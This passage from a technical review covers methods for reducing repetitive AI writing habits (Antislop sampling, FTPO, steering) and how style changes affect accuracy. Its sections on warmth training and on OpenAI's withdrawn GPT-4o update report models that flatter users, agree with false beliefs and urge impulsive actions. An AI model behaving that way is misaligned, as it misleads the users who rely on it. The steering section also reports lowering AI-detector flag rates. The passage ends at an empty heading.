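4. "Tapestry" is the only candidate left, so the sampler picks it and ignores the violation at this position from then on. Otherwise it would go back forever.

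In a story about a city, the model might instead give "tapestry" a probability of 40% and "mixture" 20% (invented figures). The ban lowers "tapestry" to 0.4%, which is 2% of the probability of "mixture", so min-p discards it. At these settings, min-p discards a banned token if any alternative originally had more than a tenth of its probability. The model is certain to choose the banned token if every alternative originally had less than a thousandth of its probability.

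Paech and colleagues found that a strength of 0.4 gave the best balance. It removed about 90% of banned patterns from ordinary stories, but did not suppress a banned phrase when the prompt demanded that the model use it three times. A banned phrase may be suppressed more often when the prompt only mentions the subject. With s at 0.4, "Tapestry" in the essay would fall to 0.000099, and the sampler would choose "Mural" about five times out of six.

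The sampler can also search for sentence patterns using regular expressions (formulas that describe a range of strings). The sampler used a set of these to eliminate "not X, but Y" from the output of a small Qwen model. But the expressions do not distinguish necessary contrasts from unnecessary ones. In the Mandarin study described in the first section, nearly half of the models' uses of the construction made a necessary correction.

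At full strength, the sampler suppressed every banned pattern in Gemma's stories, and GPT-5 scored the resulting stories slightly higher than the originals. The main drawback is slower generation, because the model has to rewrite text every time the sampler goes back, which can happen hundreds of times in one story. Output per second fell by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so a one-minute job would take about three minutes with the shorter list and 25 with the longer one. Paech and colleagues consider these worst cases, since most users would ban far fewer patterns and closer integration with the software that runs the model would reduce the slowdown. The sampler also requires the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

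### Final Token Preference Optimization

To avoid the slow sampler, Paech and colleagues train the model itself to avoid the patterns, using the examples that the sampler produces. Whenever it goes back, it records the text so far, the token that started the banned pattern and the plausible alternatives. One training example reads:

- Text so far: a request for a story, and the beginning "Once upon a time, Princess"
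- Rejected token: "Elara"
- Chosen tokens: "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya", "Isolde"

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which Liquid AI later adapted for loops, changes the model's preferences only at this last position. Its loss has three parts.

The first part raises the chosen tokens above the rejected one. Let y be a token's logit, r the rejected token, c a chosen token and m the margin by which c should win. Then

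gap = y(c) − y(r)

preference loss = Σ w × log(1 + exp(m − gap)) / Σ w

where the sums run over the chosen tokens. The weight w is (m − gap)/m, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose m is 2, "Elara" has a logit of 9 and "Freya" has 6. The gap is −3, so "Freya" has the full weight of 1 and a loss of about 5. If training brings "Elara" down to 6.5 and "Freya" up to 7.5, the gap is 1, the weight is 0.5 and the loss is about 1.3. Once "Freya" leads by 2, which makes it 7.4 times as likely as "Elara", its weight is zero and this part of the loss stops pushing it.

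The second part keeps the chosen and rejected tokens from moving too far. With y₀ for a token's logit in the original model,

target loss = average of max(|y − y₀| − τ, 0)²

where τ is a distance that each of these tokens may move freely. If τ is 1, the drop in "Elara" from 9 to 6.5 exceeds it by 1.5 and adds 2.25 before averaging.

The third part holds every other token in the vocabulary in place:

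non-target loss = average of (y − y₀)²

These tokens have no free distance, so even a small change in the logit of an unrelated word such as "the" adds to the loss. The total is

preference loss + λ₁ × target loss + λ₂ × non-target loss

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

DPO can train on the same examples, but it uses only one chosen token for each, so it may replace one overused name with another. Its loss also keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens widens, so training keeps pushing them apart even after the chosen token has become more likely than the rejected one. Its main safeguard is one setting, β, which limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

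Because FTPO penalizes changes in logits rather than in probabilities, it doesn't disturb the logits of unrelated tokens when a phrase becomes less likely. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so if training lowers "Elara" from 90% to 10%, the combined probability of all other tokens rises from 10% to 90%, even if none of their logits has changed. A penalty on changes in probability would then push on those logits to counteract the rise.

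Paech and colleagues tested the safeguards by changing them one at a time in Gemma. With the default settings, writing quality was 67.9 and the suppression rate was 84.5%. When they made the margin so large that the preference loss rarely switched off, quality fell to 19.6 and the model repeated single words. Without the target loss, quality fell to 39.7. With a target loss eight times as strong as the default, quality rose slightly to 69.7, but the suppression rate fell to 55.9%.

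### Accuracy and writing after training

The table gives results for FTPO on three models and for DPO on Gemma. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. The long-form score is Claude Sonnet 4's rating of stories about 30,000 tokens long. Diversity measures how varied a model's words and word sequences are, with each original model set to 100.

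| Model and training | Patterns | Suppression rate | MMLU | GSM8K | Long-form score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, original | – | – | 59.0% | 88.8% | 51.3 | 100 |
| Gemma, FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 55.9% | 87.6% | 47.5 | 101.1 |
| Gemma, FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 56.5% | 88.0% | 49.4 | 97.7 |
| Gemma, FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 59.2% | 88.9% | 52.3 | 95.1 |
| Gemma, DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 54.1% | 84.7% | 36.6 | 91.0 |
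| Gemma, DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 54.9% | 86.1% | 34.8 | 81.9 |
| Gemma, DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 57.1% | 86.4% | 26.9 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, original | – | – | 81.2% | 90.0% | 56.0 | 100 |
| Mistral Small, FTPO | 1,000 | 89.5% | 81.1% | 89.5% | 58.4 | 102.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | – | – | 80.1% | 92.9% | 36.8 | 100 |
| Llama, FTPO | 1,000 | 66.4% | 79.9% | 92.3% | 35.6 | 99.7 |

The conference abstract of *Antislop* puts the reduction at 90%, "while maintaining or improving performance" on MMLU, GSM8K and creative writing. None of the Gemma results fully supports this. With 2,000 patterns, FTPO exceeded 90% suppression, but MMLU fell by 3.1 points and the long-form score by 3.8. With 8,000, both scores were slightly above the original, but suppression was 83.4% and diversity fell by about 5%. The Mistral result is closest to the claim, with 89.5% suppression, a better long-form score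 and losses of half a point or less on MMLU and GSM8K.

It seems odd that the shortest list reduced accuracy the most. Chance may explain some of this, since the table has only one trained model for each list length. But the DPO models rank in the same order on both MMLU and GSM8K, so the training examples for the shorter lists may have shared some harmful feature. Paech and colleagues do not explain the result. A developer using the method should therefore test accuracy on the model and list in question rather than rely on the average result.

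FTPO did much better than DPO at every list length, especially in long stories. Part of the difference comes from DPO's β setting, which was 0.1 for the models in the table. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, a β of 1 reduced DPO's loss of quality to under 1%, but its suppression rate was then 74.7%, compared with 94.4% for FTPO.

The Llama result is weaker because that model was prone to repetition and other faults after preference training. To limit these faults, Paech and colleagues trained only its final layer, which turns internal representations into logits. This kept the model's scores within about a point of the original but left a third of the banned patterns in place.

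All the evidence on writing quality comes from model judges, whose biases an earlier section described. GPT-5 scored each story separately for grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. A judge that reads only one story can detect the broken text that token bans produce, but not repetition across stories, such as many heroines named Elara. The scores therefore show that FTPO did little damage, but are weaker evidence of whether readers find the stories fresher.

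Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the quality tests. Liquid AI reported success using FTPO against loops, but that report does not replace those tests, because Sam Paech wrote it too and it concerned reasoning rather than prose. The XTC study did use human raters, but XTC does not target particular phrases.

Readers may not agree with automatic counts. Roongta and colleagues ranked their 18 models by length, repeated openings, paragraph rhythm and stock constructions, then let website visitors choose the sloppier of two anonymous answers. The votes were too noisy to confirm or contradict the ranking.

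### New habits in place of old ones

A suppression rate covers only the patterns on the list, so it can reach 100% even as the model starts to overuse others. Suppose a model's stories contain 100 characters, 30 called Elara and the rest all with different names. If a ban on "Elara" leads the model to call those 30 characters Lyra instead, the suppression rate is 100%, but the names are as repetitive as before.

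Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, use a measure that would reveal this. It is the probability that two characters picked at random share a name:

slop ratio = Σ c(c − 1) / ( N(N − 1) )

where c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the number of all characters. In the example it is (30 × 29) / (100 × 99), or 8.8%, both before and after the ban. The researchers divide the ratio into a known part, from names that made up at least 2% of the original model's characters, and an emergent part, from all other names. The ban moves the whole 8.8% from the known part to the emergent part.

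In the study, 20 models wrote 44,782 stories in four languages. When given a fixed list of forbidden names, the models overused new names instead. The share of names that appear in civil registries also fell by more than half, so the models were inventing names to get around the list. These bans were written into prompts rather than applied to token probabilities, so the result does not apply directly to Antislop. FTPO has some protection against this shift because it promotes several alternatives at once, but its suppression rates cannot show whether that was enough.

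The diversity scores in the table can't rule out a new favourite name either, because they cover all words and one name would barely affect them. Higher lexical diversity doesn't necessarily make text more like human writing. Roongta and colleagues found that all 18 of their models had a more diverse vocabulary than the human texts in every genre they tested.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues propose a method that keeps count of names as it goes along, which they call speculative naming. The model first writes a story with placeholders for the characters. It then suggests five sets of names and gives each set a probability. A program scores each name by its share of the characters in the model's original stories or in the stories written so far, whichever is higher, and adds up the scores in each set. The chance of choosing a set is proportional to

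stated probability × exp(−λ × score)

where λ sets how strongly the program avoids common names. In an invented example, the model gives "Elara" 60% and "Marta" 40%, "Elara" has a score of 0.1, "Marta" has a score of zero and λ is 20. The program then chooses "Elara" only 17% of the time. Each choice adds to the count, so if "Marta" becomes a habit, its score rises as well.

The method reduced the average slop ratio from 7.3% to 0.4%, and the share of names found in registries stayed close to that of the original models. Writing with placeholders and asking for several sets of names lowered the ratio by 89% on average before any counting, and using the counts raised the reduction to 95%. This agrees with the earlier finding that asking for a list of answers restores much of a model's variety.

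Speculative naming needs no access to probabilities or weights, so it works with commercial models, though each story takes more than one request. It suits names because a name can be chosen once and then inserted by a program throughout a finished story. A stock phrase is harder to replace because the words around it have to fit. Mozo Quesada and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work beyond names.

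### Steering the model's internal representations

Activation steering alters the model's internal representation of the text while the model is writing, leaving the weights and the list of available tokens unchanged. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) describes how this might reduce use of the "not X but Y" construction. Researchers would collect emphatic sentences and plain paraphrases of them, then calculate the average difference between the model's representations of the two. Subtracting some of that difference during writing should make the construction rarer, with almost no extra computing. The paper presents this as possible in principle and warns that the subtraction may also weaken behaviour that users want.

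Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, tested a broader version called PASTA. They had the base and chat versions of the same model continue 25 human-written openings, averaged each version's internal representations during the continuations, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. While the chat model writes, PASTA subtracts the part of each representation that lies along this direction, as Fein and colleagues did to remove a preference for length from reward models. Anand and colleagues computed a direction for each layer and chose the one whose removal most reduced the share of texts that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, attributed to a model.

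They then tested 11 chat models on 500 new openings each. Without PASTA, Pangram flagged at least 95% of the texts from every model. With PASTA, the rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, by 36 points for a Mistral model, and by less than 10 points for the remaining three. Three other detectors also flagged fewer texts in most cases. Removing random directions from four of the models lowered Pangram's rate by at most 1.6 points, so the effect depends on which direction is removed.

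Detection rates measure a text's overall style, so they don't show which phrases have disappeared. Anand and colleagues read matched examples and found that the PASTA texts were often more direct, with less rhetorical structure and formatting. Some had also lost detail, and a few had become incoherent. Stronger subtraction lowered detection rates further but increasingly harmed fluency and relevance, so some of the apparent improvement at high settings may come from damaged text.

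At the normal setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared 50 sets of continuations and rated the PASTA texts 0.76 points lower than the ordinary chat texts for fluency and 0.74 lower for relevance. It rated the base models' texts 1.69 and 2.82 points lower, respectively. In a small check with 60 comparisons, people saw a gap of 0.50 in fluency and none in relevance. However, two of the five models in the quality test were Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, where PASTA had lowered Pangram's rate by only about 6 points, so the averages may understate the loss of quality in models whose style changed more.

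Human tests of steering are still rare. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most evaluations use automatic measures, and that several studies have found that strong steering reduces fluency. A more direct test for verbal habits would count specific phrases before and after steering and check whether the model could still use them when the context called for them, as Paech and colleagues did for their sampler.

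## Changing style by instruction or retraining, and the effect on accuracy, from 2025

Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether changing a model's style affects its accuracy, by measuring accuracy before and after the change. Developers have often assumed that it does not. A company might train its chatbot to sound friendlier, or a user might add "be brief" to a request, without expecting more factual errors.

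### Measuring "not X but Y" by genre

Federico Boggia's essay *Artificial Epanorthosis* compares several remedies for epanorthosis, the classical figure of correcting oneself for effect, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia's detector searches for that two-sentence form and for "not X, but Y" and "not only X but Y".

Two people annotated 206 passages of Italian text to check the detector, but nobody checked the English version. In passages written by models, 82% of what it flagged were real corrections. In passages written by people, only 17% were, because people mostly use "not" and "but" for ordinary contrasts. The detector also missed about half of the real corrections. These figures are rough, since only 26 passages came from models and the annotators initially agreed on just 66% of the candidates.

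Boggia then had three sizes of Claude write English texts in several genres. For each genre, Boggia calculated an index, which is the over-representation ratio measured against human texts of that genre. The table gives rates in uses per 10,000 words. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the models and people did not really differ.

| Genre | Human rate | Claude's rate | Index | p |
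|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The models seem to overuse the construction in speeches and underuse it in informal answers to questions. But with seven independent tests, there is a 30% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck. A standard correction lowers the threshold to 0.007 (0.05 divided by seven), and neither result meets it. The human speeches are also at least a century old, so part of the difference in speeches may come from changes in how people write them.

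The detector's errors could matter even more. If its Italian precision also held for English, only 2.5 of the 14.9 human hits in oratory would be real, compared with 27.5 of Claude's 33.5, and the index would be about 11. In informal answers, the real rates would be 1.4 for people and 1.1 for Claude, so most of Claude's apparent underuse would disappear. These corrected figures are not estimates, because the calculation ignores missed uses and differences between genres. Still, a detector with different error rates on human and model text can change the measured size of a habit several times over.

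### Remedies for one construction

Boggia tested the remedies on Italian speeches, promotional texts and arguments. The starting rates differ because each test used its own prompts and samples.

| Remedy | Rate before | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | −72% |
| One-line instruction, argument | 56.9 | 17.2 | −70% |
| One-line instruction, promotional | 32.3 | 16.8 | −48% |
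| Best of six answers | 59.9 | 20.9 | −65% |
| Rewriting the draft | 59.9 | 0.0 | −100% |
| DPO | 60.3 | 68.9 | +14% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.4 | 1.7 | −98% |
| Fine-tuned adapter at half strength | 61.4 | 23.4 | −62% |
| Fine-tuned adapter at three-quarters strength | 61.4 | 6.7 | −89% |

The instruction told Claude to write affirmatively and listed the forms to avoid. The two larger models stopped using the construction altogether, while the smallest only halved its use and remained above the human rate. Their average is therefore close to the rate in human Italian texts, which is about 14 in oratory and 12 in argument. The reduction for promotional texts could easily be chance (p = 0.43).

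Best-of-six sampling generates six answers and keeps the one with the fewest detected corrections. This takes about six times as much compute as generating a single answer. Because the same detector selected and scored the answers, the method will tend to favor answers whose corrections the detector misses. The true reduction is therefore probably smaller than 65%.

Rewriting adds a second pass that turns the draft into plain statements. The earlier *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) found that readers often preferred model-edited paragraphs to a model's unedited ones. The editing model was good at deleting an unnecessary explanation after a comma, but worse when a sentence needed new material. For example, where a professional writer added that a character was "always leaving a 22% tip", the model only paraphrased the original.

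DPO made the habit worse, although the model had learned to rank the plain version of each training text above the emphatic one. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two versions. Suppose the plain version starts at 2 in a million and the emphatic one at 4 in a million. If training lowers these probabilities to 1 and 0.5 in a million, the ranking is correct and the loss has fallen, but the model is less likely to write either version. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may contain the construction more often.

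Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by raising the probability of the plain texts directly. But the comparison with DPO was uneven, because fine-tuning used 797 examples and a larger adapter, while DPO used 570 examples. DPO can also reduce some habits, since it suppressed most of the banned phrases in the Antislop experiments.

### Matching the human rate

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the "not X but Y" construction, which is too much if some uses are necessary, as many were in the Mandarin study. A model that never uses it must correct a mistaken assumption another way or leave it uncorrected.

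Boggia therefore scaled the adapter's effect, with 0 meaning no change and 1 meaning full strength.

| Strength | Oratory | Promotional | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Human rate | about 14 | – | about 12 |

No single adapter setting suits every genre. At 0.75, the model matches the human rate in arguments but no longer uses the construction in speeches. At 0.25, its promotional texts are worse than with no adapter. Each figure comes from only 12 short texts, so some of the unevenness may be due to chance. The human rate for arguments comes from one author, the 18th-century jurist Cesare Beccaria.

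Boggia proposes averaging the absolute value of the index's logarithm to summarize all genres in one number. The English indices average about 1.2, which looks nearly human because overuse in some genres cancels underuse in others. With the logarithms, the typical error is a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. The measure becomes infinite for a model that never uses the construction, so eliminating the construction can't improve a model's score.

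Even exactly matching the human rate would not guarantee good writing. Suppose a model uses the construction 20 times, 9 of which are necessary, and the human rate would be 9. A remedy that deletes the 11 unnecessary uses reaches the human rate, but so does one that deletes the 9 necessary uses and 2 others. To tell these remedies apart, someone has to judge the remaining uses in context and check that the text's meaning has not changed. Boggia recommends such checks but did not carry them out, so the fine-tuned model's texts may have lost content along with the construction.

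### Training for warmth

Changing a model's tone can change its answers to factual questions. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found this effect in five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their meaning. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten responses for two passes and tested it on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

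The paper reports that the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the originals. The average increase across all models and tests varied with what the user had added to the question, but it was mostly about 10 points or less.

| Question | Additional errors in warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 7.4 |
| User expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
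| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user said they were feeling down and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm model sympathized and agreed.

Standard benchmarks would have missed most of this because their prompts don't express sadness or mistaken beliefs. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about as well on MMLU and GSM8K, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

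To test whether fine-tuning itself, rather than warmth, had raised the error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same responses in a direct, unemotional "cold" style and trained three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. Warmth therefore seems to be responsible, although the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in other ways. The warm answers were shorter than the originals, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

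Instructing the models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, although accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in one model when users stated wrong beliefs. Training these models to be colder generally reduced accuracy little or not at all, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove flattery.

The cause is still uncertain. People often soften or withhold unwelcome truths to be kind, and a model may have learned to associate kindness with doing this. GPT-4o's rewrites may also have weakened some corrections. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals, which would catch a common fault but could miss a rare one.

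### Edits that change the meaning

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, by Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues, tested whether models leave a writer's argument alone when asked to correct grammar, as people expect. The study used 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

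One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In its grammar edit, Claude changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the comparison, so the reason no longer supports the conclusion. Claude also deleted "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

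Abdulhai and colleagues measured such changes across all the essays by comparing embeddings of the drafts before and after editing. The students' own revisions moved the embeddings a little, in many different directions. The models' edits moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal changes or to fix only grammar. When asked for minimal edits, the models still used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns.

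An embedding can also shift when only the style changes, so the distances alone don't prove that the arguments changed. The examples are stronger evidence, but they don't show how often a grammar edit reverses a claim. Some experts also asked for better evidence or reasoning in their comments, so a model that followed those comments would have had to go beyond grammar. The comments can't explain all the changes, though, since the models changed the essays even more without them.

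In a separate experiment, participants wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by those who relied heavily on a model were neutral 69% more often than essays by people who had no access to one. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

These results suggest that rewriting a model's output to remove every "not X but Y" could also remove a qualification or reverse a claim. If the new text is fluent, readers have no reason to suspect the change.

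### Instructions to be brief

Asking a model for a shorter answer can remove corrections of mistakes along with the padding. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on questions drawn partly from satirical articles and misleading posts. When instructed in the system prompt to answer briefly, 11 of the models were significantly worse at resisting misinformation than with a neutral prompt, by up to 20%.

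One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won an election. A model can answer in one word by naming a country, but it needs at least a sentence to reject the question by explaining that the story is false.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that brevity can also improve accuracy. On a set of 115 problems, limiting answers to 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading tasks raised large models' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points and lowered small models' accuracy by 3.1. Hakim suggests that the large models had been making errors by elaborating too much.

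The choice of problems makes this gain hard to interpret. Hakim started with 1,485 and kept only those on which large models had done worse than small ones. To take an extreme case, suppose a model gets a random 10% of questions wrong with any prompt. If a researcher keeps only the questions it got wrong with one prompt, its accuracy on them will rise from zero to 90% with another prompt that is no better. Some of the 26-point gain may have arisen this way. Results for the other 1,370 problems would show whether brevity helps in general. Even on the selected problems, brevity did not reduce the large models' disadvantage on BoolQ, which required them to combine information from several sentences. Asking for only the answer, without reasoning, lowered accuracy for both large and small models.

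Accuracy on short questions does not measure whether a longer answer has left something out. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compares answers from ten models with reference answers by finding the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the model's answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. Asking Gemma 2 9B to be brief raised its precision from 21.3% to 41.5% but lowered its recall from 57.0% to 46.0%. Recall fell in six of the ten models and rose slightly in the other four, so some models could shorten their answers without losing more of the reference. The measure counts only matching words, so it would treat a good paraphrase as missing content.

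Training a model on concise examples may be safer for accuracy than instructing it to be concise. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a model trained this way to answer questions about images, which gave shorter answers than comparable models and remained competitive in accuracy. Refusals, which are short, explained at most 1.8% of the difference in length. The cold fine-tuning by Ibrahim and colleagues is consistent with this, since its rewrites were concise as well as unemotional.

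### Fixed formats

Software often needs a model's answer in a fixed format such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) raised the concern that such formats weaken models' reasoning. It also found that measured accuracy depends heavily on how a program reads the answer. For one set of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy was 43.7% when the program searched for a fixed phrase and 75.5% when another model read the answers. A change of format can therefore appear to lower accuracy only because the program failed to find correct answers.

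A developer can request a format in the prompt or enforce it by blocking every token that would break its rules (constrained decoding). In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested each approach separately with four formats, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. When a program could not read an answer in the requested format, they used other methods to recover it, so that the scores would reflect reasoning. The table gives averages across the tests and formats for six of the ten models tested.

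| Model | Accuracy with no format | Change when requested (points) | Change when also enforced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open models lost accuracy on average. Requesting a format in the prompt caused most of the loss, and enforcing the format usually added a little more. The three newest commercial models lost no accuracy when the prompt only requested a format. GPT-5.4 nano lost a lot of accuracy under enforcement, but its accuracy with enforced JSON did not fall on average, so the loss came from the other three formats.

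The open models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered freely first and then put the answer into the required format. The same approach helped with prose. A model judge scored Qwen3 32B's writing 6.8 points lower in quality when it wrote directly in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, but only 0.5 points lower when it wrote the text first and added the markup later. The scores changed little after the researchers stripped out the markup, so the symbols alone did not explain the drop.

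Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement by itself should never do harm. Suppose a model has finished reasoning and gives the correct answer a probability of 60%, a wrong answer in the right format 20%, and answers in the wrong format 20%. Blocking the wrong format leaves the first two, and the correct answer's share rises to 60/80, or 75%. In general, if Z is the share of probability that the rules allow at each step towards the correct answer, multiplied over all the steps, then

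new probability of the correct answer = old probability ÷ Z

Since Z cannot exceed 1, the probability cannot fall. The proof assumes that the rules allow the correct answer and that the reasoning stays the same. Rules that apply while the model is still reasoning can exclude useful steps, and then the probability could rise or fall.

In experiments with open models, enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and expected format were the same. For example, it raised Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9% on a task of joining the last letters of several names. Lee and colleagues found small losses, apparently in part because they scored answers differently. They gave credit for a correct answer in a broken format, while Nguyen, Silva and colleagues counted it as wrong, so enforcement could raise scores just by making answers readable. Both groups agree that the wording of the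 request usually matters more than blocking tokens.

Accuracy also depends on how much room the model has to reason. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini solved about 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems when it reasoned freely and 51% when the only format requirement was valid JSON, a difference that could be due to chance. Detailed JSON instructions lowered the figure to 34%. When the researchers forced the model to reply with a tool call, it filled in the fields without reasoning first and solved 10%.

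### Naming a forbidden word

An instruction such as "do not use the word 'delve'" puts the word into the model's context, which could make the model more likely to use it. The idea comes from psychology, where people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested whether telling a model not to mention a word can backfire. They gave nine open models this instruction, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability. In most of the models, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of text, but GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such difference. This comparison can't show that the prohibition backfired, because any recent mention of a word may make it more likely. Several of the models, such as GPT-2, had also never been trained to follow instructions.

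Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how likely Qwen2.5 7B was to complete each of 2,500 sentences, such as "The capital of France is", with the expected word. The model then had to complete the sentences with one word after an instruction not to use the expected one. When the word's original probability was below 20%, the model used it in 5% of its answers. When that probability was 80% or more, the model used the word in 44%, so the instruction prevented many uses of the most likely words but still failed often.

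The prohibition sometimes made the forbidden word more likely. This happened in about 16% of all the sentences, including 27% of the failures, where the model's most likely answer broke the rule, and 13% of the rest. In most failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability too little or hardly changed it. It typically backfired only in failures where the word had been unlikely to begin with. In those failures, which made up 62 of about 1,000 sentences, the instruction raised the word's probability by an average of 41 percentage points.

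These were one-word answers from one small model, and the forbidden word was usually the best answer. In ordinary prose a model has many good alternatives to "delve", so a prohibition should be easier to follow. Boggia's instruction listed the forms Claude should avoid and still reduced their use. A long list of banned words may still do some harm if it includes words the model would rarely have used anyway. Rana suggests describing what to write instead, or naming a category rather than the word, but has not tested either.

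### Scoring style, correctness and coverage together

Wu and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and coverage when testing style instructions, using paired tasks and human raters who don't know which model wrote each answer.

1. Choose the tasks before seeing any results. Include questions with known answers, some with a false premise or a user who is sad and mistaken, as well as texts to edit and requests that call for the construction under study.
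2. For each task, write down the correct answer and the points that a complete response must include. For editing tasks, list the claims and qualifications that have to survive.
3. Run every task several times with and without the remedy. If the remedy is a form of training, also train a control model on the same material in a different style.
4. Have raters judge whether each use of the pattern was warranted. If a detector selected the answers or training data, do not use it alone to score them.
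5. Score correctness separately from format, so that an unreadable correct answer does not count as a reasoning error.

An answer passes if it contains no unwarranted use, is correct and covers all required points. The following results are invented and, for simplicity, include one answer per task.

| Measure (200 tasks) | Original model | With a style instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No unwarranted use | 120 (60%) | 184 (92%) |
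| Correct | 180 (90%) | 172 (86%) |
| Covers all required points | 170 (85%) | 140 (70%) |
| Passes on all three | 96 (48%) | 118 (59%) |

The instruction improves the combined score by 11 percentage points but doubles the number of incomplete answers. This may be acceptable for chatty emails, but it would not be for medical advice. Evaluators should therefore report the combined score alongside the separate ones and set a limit in advance on how much correctness and coverage may fall.

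Because both versions answer the same tasks, the evaluators can count how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose 22 answers went from correct to incorrect and 14 went from incorrect to correct. The net loss is 8 answers, or 4 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 2. The difference is not statistically significant, but this does not rule out harm from the instruction. If the evaluators set the largest acceptable loss at 3 points, they need to test more tasks before they can approve the instruction.

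## Tracing habits to the training reward, from 2025

A developer who can find the part of training that rewards a habit can change that part instead of correcting the output afterwards. But someone has to notice the habit first, and standard tests can miss it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal.

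The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. Users' approval was a poor check for it, since the same kind of approval had become part of the reward. OpenAI released the update and began a full rollback four days after the rollout started. It said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before releases and let such problems block a release even when the measured results looked good.

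### The goblin investigation

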